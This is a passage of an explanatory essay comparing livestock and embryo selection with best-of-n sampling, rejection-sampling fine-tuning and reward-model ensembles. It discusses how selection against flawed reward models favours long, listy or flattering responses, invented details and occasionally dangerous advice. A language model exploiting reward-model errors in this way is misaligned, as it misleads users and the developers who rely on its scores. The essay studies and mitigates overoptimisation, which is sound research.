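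Scores also lose accuracy over rounds of selection. Breeders refit theirs with measurements from each new generation, but the intermediate embryos would never become adults with traits to measure. If accuracy fell by 20% per round, twelve rounds would produce the same gain as 4.7 rounds at the original accuracy. If it fell by 3%, they would produce the same gain as about 10. Human scores rely on far larger samples than the score for hens and less on close relatives, so their decline may be closer to the slower rate. But no study has measured this decline over a dozen generations of strong selection in people, and the calculation leaves out the loss of variance.

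### Training a language model on its best responses

With a language model, a round takes days or weeks. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples responses to many prompts, scores them, trains the model on the highest-scoring ones, and samples from the trained model to start the next round.

Several versions appeared in 2023. RAFT keeps the best response to each prompt. ReST, from Google DeepMind, keeps every response above a cutoff and raises the cutoff in steps before sampling again. Meta used the method to train the chat version of Llama 2 and added reinforcement learning only in the last round. At first, Meta trained each version only on winners from the round before, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier rounds, much as a breeder might use stored semen from older bulls.

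Developers have continued to use the method. Llama 3 went through six rounds in 2024, usually with 10 to 30 responses per prompt. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek sampled from a partly trained model, kept about 600,000 correct reasoning responses and added 200,000 other examples. It then went back to the original base model and trained it on the combined set. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning both before and after this step.

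### Learning to imitate best-of-n

Training a model on the winners only roughly reproduces the best-of-n distribution. Other methods try to match that distribution exactly, so that one draw from the trained model replaces n draws and a selection. Best-of-n is a good target because it raises the win rate almost as much as any method can at the same KL divergence from the original model.

BoNBoN, by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, trains on both the best and the worst of n responses. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by nuⁿ⁻¹, so the developer can calculate how much the best should gain on the worst. On average, the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities should rise by:

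(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This difference is 1 for n = 2 and about 18 for n = 8. The training moves the model toward it but not past it, and also teaches the model to produce the winning responses.

BOND, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, estimates each response's percentile by comparing it with other samples. It then penalizes the model for writing too few of the responses that best-of-n would often choose and too many of those it would rarely choose. BOND also works in rounds, selecting from a recent version of the model instead of the original. Google reports using an improved version of BOND to train Gemma 3, a family of open models from 2025.

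### Where new variation comes from

If a model learned to imitate best-of-4 perfectly, five rounds would amount to best-of-1,024 from the original model, with an intensity of 3.25 rather than 5.15. The chance that the best of four responses from the original model falls below percentile u is u⁴. For the best of four responses from the trained model, the chance is (u⁴)⁴, or u¹⁶, the same as for best-of-16 from the original model, and each further round multiplies the exponent by four. The developer saves computing time, because each round needs only four samples per prompt, but the intensity is still limited by the slow growth of i(n).

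The table shows this process for normally distributed scores with an initial accuracy of 0.50. The last column gives how often two responses to the same prompt are identical, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Rounds | Equivalent selection from the original model | Average score (SD) | Accuracy of the score | Identical pairs, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
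| 1 | best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 2.3 times |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.30 | 8.3 times |
| 3 | best of 64 | 2.34 | 0.25 | 32 times |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 3.25 | 0.20 | 512 times |

Selection removes differences that the score can detect and leaves those it can't, as it does in livestock. The reward model's accuracy therefore falls even though it makes no new kind of error.

Breeding avoids this limit through recombination. Two parents can carry different favorable variants, and some of their offspring inherit both sets, a combination that may never have existed in the original population. Imitation has no comparable step. If one winning response has the clearest structure and another has the best evidence, training makes both responses more likely but does not combine their strengths.

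A real model may still do better than perfect imitation, because training on one prompt changes its behavior on others. A model that learns from its selected responses to check its arithmetic could apply the habit everywhere and write responses the original would almost never produce. The method does not guarantee this, however, whereas sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation.

The developer otherwise depends on random sampling to vary the candidates. Choosing tokens more randomly adds variety but also mistakes. New prompts help only if the model still gives varied answers to each one.

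### Fresh comparisons for the reward model

The reward model can also go out of date, as a polygenic score does. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model learns from the original model's responses, few of which deserve high rewards, so it becomes unreliable as the responses improve. The remedy, similar to refitting in livestock, is to have people compare responses from the latest model and to retrain the reward model on those comparisons before the next round.

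*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a small Pythia language model. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of new responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

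In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the language model had moved about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because this gave it more data. But training it on only the latest comparisons, with no more of them than in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so it mattered how recent the comparisons were as well as how many there were. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some of the problem remained after the fourth.

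Starting each round from the original language model and training it with the improved reward model was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, its responses became less varied, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Averaging the parameters of older and newer versions helped, but could not correct the runs that had gone most wrong.

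Reinforcement learning moved these models much further than selection would. Five rounds of perfect best-of-4 imitation produce a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats, so performance should decline less steeply under rejection-sampling fine-tuning, although no experiment here tested this. Fresh comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, but a developer who has saved the original parameters can return to the original model after any number of rounds, which needs only computing time. A breeder can return to the original population only with stored semen or embryos, or with an unselected herd like the one in Minnesota.

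## Selecting with allowance for the score's errors

When breeders found that selecting for milk had made cows less fertile, they began to score fertility too and chose animals on both scores together. Developers of language models have tried similar changes to best-of-n. Some average the scores of several reward models, some limit how far selection can favor any one response, and some lower the reward of responses that look unfamiliar.

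### The selection index

The plant breeder H. Fairfield Smith in 1936 and the animal breeder Lanoy Hazel in 1943 worked out the best way to combine several scores. Their selection index ranks candidates by the total value that the scores predict:

index = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₖsₖ, with weights b = P⁻¹Ca

Here sⱼ is a candidate's jth score, and a lists the value of one unit of each trait. C contains the covariances between the scores and the traits, so a more reliable score gets more weight. P contains the covariances among the scores, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the index from double-counting information that the scores share.

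If the scores are measured in standard deviations and each predicts its own trait as well as all the scores together could, the weight of each score is the value of its trait times r × σ. As with shrinkage, a less accurate score counts for less.

Suppose a dairy breeder values one standard deviation of milk yield as much as one of fertility. The milk score has an accuracy of 0.5 and the fertility score 0.3. The two scores correlate at −1/3, so the milk score correlates at −0.1 with fertility. The index is then 0.5 times the milk score plus 0.3 times the fertility score. The table gives the expected result, in rounded standard deviations, of choosing the best of ten animals.

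| Selection on | Milk yield | Fertility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk score alone | +0.77 | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| Both scores, equal weights | +0.44 | +0.27 | 0.71 |
| Restricted index | +0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Smith–Hazel index | +0.63 | +0.13 | 0.75 |

The restricted index maximizes the gain in milk while holding fertility constant. It gives the fertility score one-third of the milk score's weight, because 0.3 × 1/3 cancels the side effect of −0.1. The breeder gives up only about 6% of the gain in milk.

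The loss in milk gain is this small only if the fertility score is reasonably accurate. If its accuracy were 0.1 and the other correlations stayed the same, the fertility score would need as much weight as the milk score, and the gain in milk would fall to 0.44. The breeder also has to know how strongly the milk score correlates with fertility. If that correlation were really −0.2, an index designed for −0.1 would still lower fertility by 0.16 standard deviations.

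### The price of selecting on several traits

Couples who screen embryos can use an index too. Karavani and colleagues derived the gain in each trait when a couple ranks embryos by a weighted sum of scores. It equals the gain from selecting on that trait alone, multiplied by the correlation between the trait's score and the weighted sum. If T scores, in standard deviations, have equal weights and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ, the multiplier is:

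√((1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T)

| Number of traits | ρ = +0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 81% | 71% | 67% |
| 5 | 66% | 45% | 35% |
| 10 | 61% | 32% | 10% |

When the scores for T traits are independent, selecting equally on all of them multiplies the gain in each by 1/√T. Under the 2019 scores, a couple with five embryos could gain 2.4 cm of height or 2.6 IQ points by selecting on one trait, or about 1.7 cm and 1.8 points by selecting equally on both. At the most negative correlation possible, ρ = −1/(T − 1), every embryo has the same total score, so the couple gains nothing.

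Selecting on the index brings a smaller gain in each trait but can bring a larger total gain. If a couple values two independent traits equally and the scores are equally accurate, a gain of 71% in each adds up to 141% of the gain from selecting on a single trait. The couple still has to decide how many centimeters of height are worth an IQ point, and how much of either would justify a higher risk of diabetes.

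### Averaging several reward models

A developer could build the same kind of index from separate rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity. Most research on combining reward models has instead aimed to score one quality more reliably. Averaging the rewards from an ensemble, a group of reward models that all predict the same thing, partly cancels out the errors particular to each model.

In the earlier example of a score with an accuracy of 0.5, the true value had a variance of 1 and the error had a variance of 3. Averaging k models divides the independent part of the error variance by k but leaves the shared part unchanged.

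| Share of the error variance common to all models | Accuracy of one model | Average of five | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| One-third | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Two-thirds | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The developer can also treat disagreement among reward models as a warning. Suppose five models give one response rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give a second response 1.8. The averages are 2 and 1.8, so averaging picks the first response, even though four of the five models rated it lower. The worst-case rule ranks responses by their lowest reward, so it picks the second. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, it lowers the first response's score from 2 to 0 and leaves the second at 1.8.

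These rules require the models' rewards to be on the same scale. But only differences between rewards for the same prompt are meaningful, so one model might add 5 to every reward for a prompt and another might subtract 5. The lowest reward would then nearly always come from the second model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair toward a sum of zero.

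Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with best-of-n. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated the responses, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. Each ensemble had five small reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among human raters.

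With reward models of 44 million parameters, the gold reward did not decline under the worst-case or variance rule, even at 12,500 candidates. Plain averaging also prevented a decline when the labels were correct, but not when a quarter were wrong. At the largest n, ensembles achieved up to about 30% more gold reward than single models when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% more when a quarter were wrong. The method requires no additional human labels, and fine-tuning five copies of a small model takes little compute, but each candidate must then be scored five times.

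### When the whole ensemble makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion by examining why an ensemble's members differ. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, also with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all with almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Yet two reward models built from different language models chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

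Reward models built on the same original model agreed more, including about responses that the others rated lower. Ensembles that varied only the last stage of training, as Coste and colleagues' did, were therefore less useful:

| Scoring method, summarization task | Win rate against the unselected model |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one original model | 87.3% |
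| Five reward models from five original models | 90% |

The results of these contests come from a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, which may therefore share some of the ensemble's errors. Ratings from PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, also favored the ensembles' choices over those of single reward models. But for a chatbot task with 32 candidates, PaLM 2's ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

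Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly 50%. Training with an ensemble that judged summaries doubled the summaries' length. Training with one that judged factual consistency produced short summaries with fewer numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for error. All the members of an ensemble favored the same features, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing disagreement could correct these errors. Training moves a model further than best-of-n usually does, but the same problem would also affect best-of-n.

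The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which does little to make the ensemble's members overrate any particular kind of response. Human raters, however, may have consistent preferences that every member trained on their choices can learn. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the general result for optimal reweighting with bounded rewards. As an ensemble of k members grows, its outcome approaches what the average reward would produce, with a difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only gets closer to the biased outcome.

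Both experiments on ensembles used models that are tiny by current standards. Larger reward models probably make fewer errors, but a developer who trains five of them on the same comparisons should still expect them to share some errors.

### Whether best-of-n is the best use of a flawed score

A developer with only one reward model could change the selection rule instead. Theorists disagree about whether this can improve on best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Adam Block is an author of the main papers on both sides. Their theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions about what the reward model gets right and what the developer wants.

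Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the reward is numerically close to the true value. They measure the error by

ε² = average of (reward − true value)² over the reference model's responses

and judge a selection rule by how much true value it loses compared with a better model. Their bound for best-of-n has two parts. One is roughly proportional to 1/n and reflects the risk that the batch contains no very good response. The other is √n × ε and reflects the growing influence of errors.

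An example shows where √n comes from. Suppose 1% of responses get 0.1 too much reward and all other rewards are exact. The average squared error is 0.01 × 0.1², so ε is 0.01. But if the overrated responses outscore the rest, best-of-100 selects one of them 63% of the time, and the typical error of a selected response is close to √100 × 0.01, or 0.1.

If n is chosen to balance the two parts, the loss shrinks as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n can guarantee a better rate, while another selection rule can make the loss shrink in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants, when ε is 0.001, the loss can be as large as 0.01 under best-of-n and 0.001 under the other rule.

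That rule multiplies each response's probability by

max(0, (reward − cutoff) / β)

The developer chooses β, and a program sets the cutoff so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. Responses below the cutoff are never selected, and the multiplier rises in a straight line from 0 at the cutoff to 10 at a reward of 1. The average reward of the selected response is 0.93, the same as with best-of-14, but best-of-14 makes the top response 14 times as likely instead of 10.

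In practice, the program estimates the cutoff from a batch of responses. It then goes through them in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and stops at the first one it accepts. A larger batch makes the estimate more precise and the program less likely to reject every response, but it doesn't raise the limit of 10, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Under best-of-n, by contrast, n determines both how widely the developer searches and how strongly selection favors the top scores.

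### Results for the regularized rule

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on tests with right and wrong answers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percent, relative to a single response from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each cell lists best-of-8,192 first and the new rule second.

| Test | OASST reward model | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
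| Mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) | −5.6 / −0.7 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +16.2 / +21.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +3.3 / +3.4 | +15.4 / +18.4 | +41.7 / +41.5 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The new rule clearly prevented a loss with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error. The comparison also favors the new rule, because the researchers used the best β they found but did not tune n. A developer might have avoided much of the loss just by stopping at a smaller n.

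Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because the answers are either right or wrong. If a tenth of the responses are right, an ideal rule makes each of them ten times as likely, and best-of-n with a few dozen candidates comes close to that. When quality varies by degree, the ideal rule may need to raise the probability of a few outstanding responses far more than that of good ones. Best-of-n can do this only with a larger n, which also raises the probability of overrated responses.

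### The case for measuring win rate

Sriraman and Block object to judging a reward model by its squared error. If a developer doubles every reward, the squared error changes but best-of-n still picks the same response. Developers also train most reward models on comparisons, so they may have no true number to measure the error against. Their bound, described earlier, therefore uses pairwise error and win rate. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal, while Huang and colleagues' rule can do much worse.

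A reward model can do well on one measure of error and badly on the other. If it doubles every true reward, it ranks the responses perfectly, but its squared error can be large. If most responses are almost equally good, tiny errors can scramble their order while the squared error stays close to zero.

The choice between the two goals matters most when failures are rare but severe. In the earlier example where 1 response in 1,000 is unsound but gets the top reward, suppose the unsound responses give dangerous medical advice and all others are ranked correctly. The reward model misorders only about 0.2% of pairs. Best-of-10 selects dangerous advice 1% of the time, which lowers its win rate by only about one percentage point. But if one such response does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary improvements do good, that 1% outweighs the benefit of selection. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this limit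 by proving that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about expected true value.

Under Sriraman and Block's assumptions, best-of-n still gets worse at large n, so they propose a simple variant. The developer draws n responses, keeps the fraction 1/M with the highest rewards, and picks one of those at random. If M is 10 and n is large, this is the same as the earlier cutoff rule that accepts only the top 10%. No response can become much more than M times as likely as it was before selection, however large n is.

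Picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000 candidates selects dangerous advice 1% of the time, about as often as best-of-10, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. But this variant also loses most of the benefit of a large batch. With a perfect score, its win rate can't exceed 1 − 1/(2M), or 95% for M = 10, while best-of-1,000 reaches 99.9%. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers can tune n.

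### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give each side some support. They note that a response that begins with a refusal and then provides harmful instructions may win against one that provides them directly, although both are unsafe. Win rate would count this as progress, which is a reason to prefer Huang and colleagues' goal. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues also note that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which response people prefer, not by how much. Its numerical errors can be large even if it fits the comparisons perfectly, so the usual training gives developers little reason to rely on Huang and colleagues' assumption.

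They also tested best-of-n with up to 10,000 candidates on summarization and on safe responses to harmful requests. At every KL divergence, its average reward was close to the highest that any method could achieve, while three common training methods fell well short. This extends the earlier results on win rate to average reward. The tests don't settle the dispute, because they used the same reward to select and evaluate the responses, so the results don't show how much the reward model's errors hurt best-of-n.

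A better test would use open-ended tasks with trustworthy ratings of response quality. Researchers would choose n, β and M on some prompts and compare the three rules on others, reporting both average quality and win rate. Huang and colleagues' main experiments used tasks whose answers were either right or wrong, and Sriraman and Block's paper is theoretical. If best-of-n with a well-chosen n matched the other two rules on average quality, developers would have little reason to use the more complicated rules.

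Until then, the harm a bad response could do is a reasonable guide. Developers can rely on win rate if their system helps users write birthday messages, since a poor message does little more harm than a mediocre one. If the system gives medical advice, they need to know how bad the worst selected responses are, which comparisons alone do not show.

### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Limits on selection treat all high-scoring responses alike, whether or not their rewards are reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead proposes a penalty that varies by response, on the assumption that a reward model is more likely to be wrong about responses unlike its usual inputs.

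To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers record the reward model's internal activity as it reads typical responses, then train a second, smaller network to predict that activity. The predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of response and poor for unusual ones. The adjusted score is:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the second network requires typical prompts and responses but no true labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the response once more. The method reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that gives programs a bonus for high prediction error so that they explore new situations.

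In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, wrote up to 512 responses per question, and the OASST reward model scored them. The researchers trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K's training questions, then used it on GSM8K's test questions, on MATH-500, which has much harder mathematics, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics.

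| Test | Selection on | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | reward and penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | reward and penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |

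On GSM8K, the combination raised the best accuracy by 3.3 points and prevented most of the decline. The paper's results include a fall of 1.5 points from the peak, although the paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n.

On the two harder tests, the penalty alone did better than the combination. Selecting this way means choosing the most typical response, regardless of quality. It can only beat the combination if the reward does more harm than good among the leading candidates. On such tasks, a developer would do better to replace the reward model than to correct it.

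Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was long, wrong and lacked the required final answer line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct response in the right format rose from 976th place to first. The 1.7% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a formatting problem, because many of the benchmark's questions are multiple choice and random guessing would score much higher. A simple check that each response ends with an answer might have prevented some of these failures.

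The penalty improved accuracy over a fairly wide range of weights. In separate runs on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 candidates was 71.2% without the penalty, 76.0% with a weight of 0.4, 81.0% with 0.8 and 79.8% with the penalty alone. Choosing the weight for a new task still requires some true labels, because the best weight depends on how reliable the reward is.

The second network's training target and size also affected the results. When the researchers trained it to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Larger versions predicted the reward model's activity more accurately but were less useful for selection, apparently because they also predicted it well for unusual responses.

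The penalty doesn't help with mistakes that are common in typical responses. If a language model often flatters its users, a flattering response is typical, so it keeps its high reward. The penalty can also rule out a response that is unusual because it is better than most, such as a shorter proof by a method the model rarely uses.

### Qualities that nobody measures

None of these methods reliably protects a quality that nobody measures. In the earlier calculation, for example, raters overlooked invented details, and best-of-16 increased the share of responses containing them from 10% to about 17%.

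An ensemble can make this worse. Suppose five reward models share the preference for invented details, but each otherwise has an accuracy of 0.5 and errors independent of the others'. Averaging them improves the selected responses in other respects but raises the share with an invented detail from 17% to about 22%. Averaging reduces the noise in the rewards, so the shared preference has more influence on the ranking.

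The other methods do little better. Invented details appear in a tenth of ordinary drafts, so the penalty for unfamiliar responses would barely reduce them. If no response could become more than ten times as likely, every selected response could still contain an invention. An index could correct the problem only if someone checked facts and turned the results into a score. American dairy breeders, likewise, could not use an index to correct for fertility until they had a score for it.

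A developer who suspects the problem can find it with modest effort. Checking the facts in 400 random drafts and 400 selected ones would reveal a rise from 10% to 17% in the share with factual errors about four times out of five. Knowing which quality to check is harder. Saving one random draft alongside each selected response helps, much as the University of Minnesota kept a herd of unselected cows. Anyone who later suspects a side effect can then compare the two sets, even if nobody considered that quality during selection.

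Embryo screening offers no such check for decades. The only protection that requires no measurement is weaker selection, which also reduces the gain. If the traits are linearly related to the score, choosing the best of five embryos instead of ten shrinks both the gain in the wanted trait and every side effect by about a quarter.
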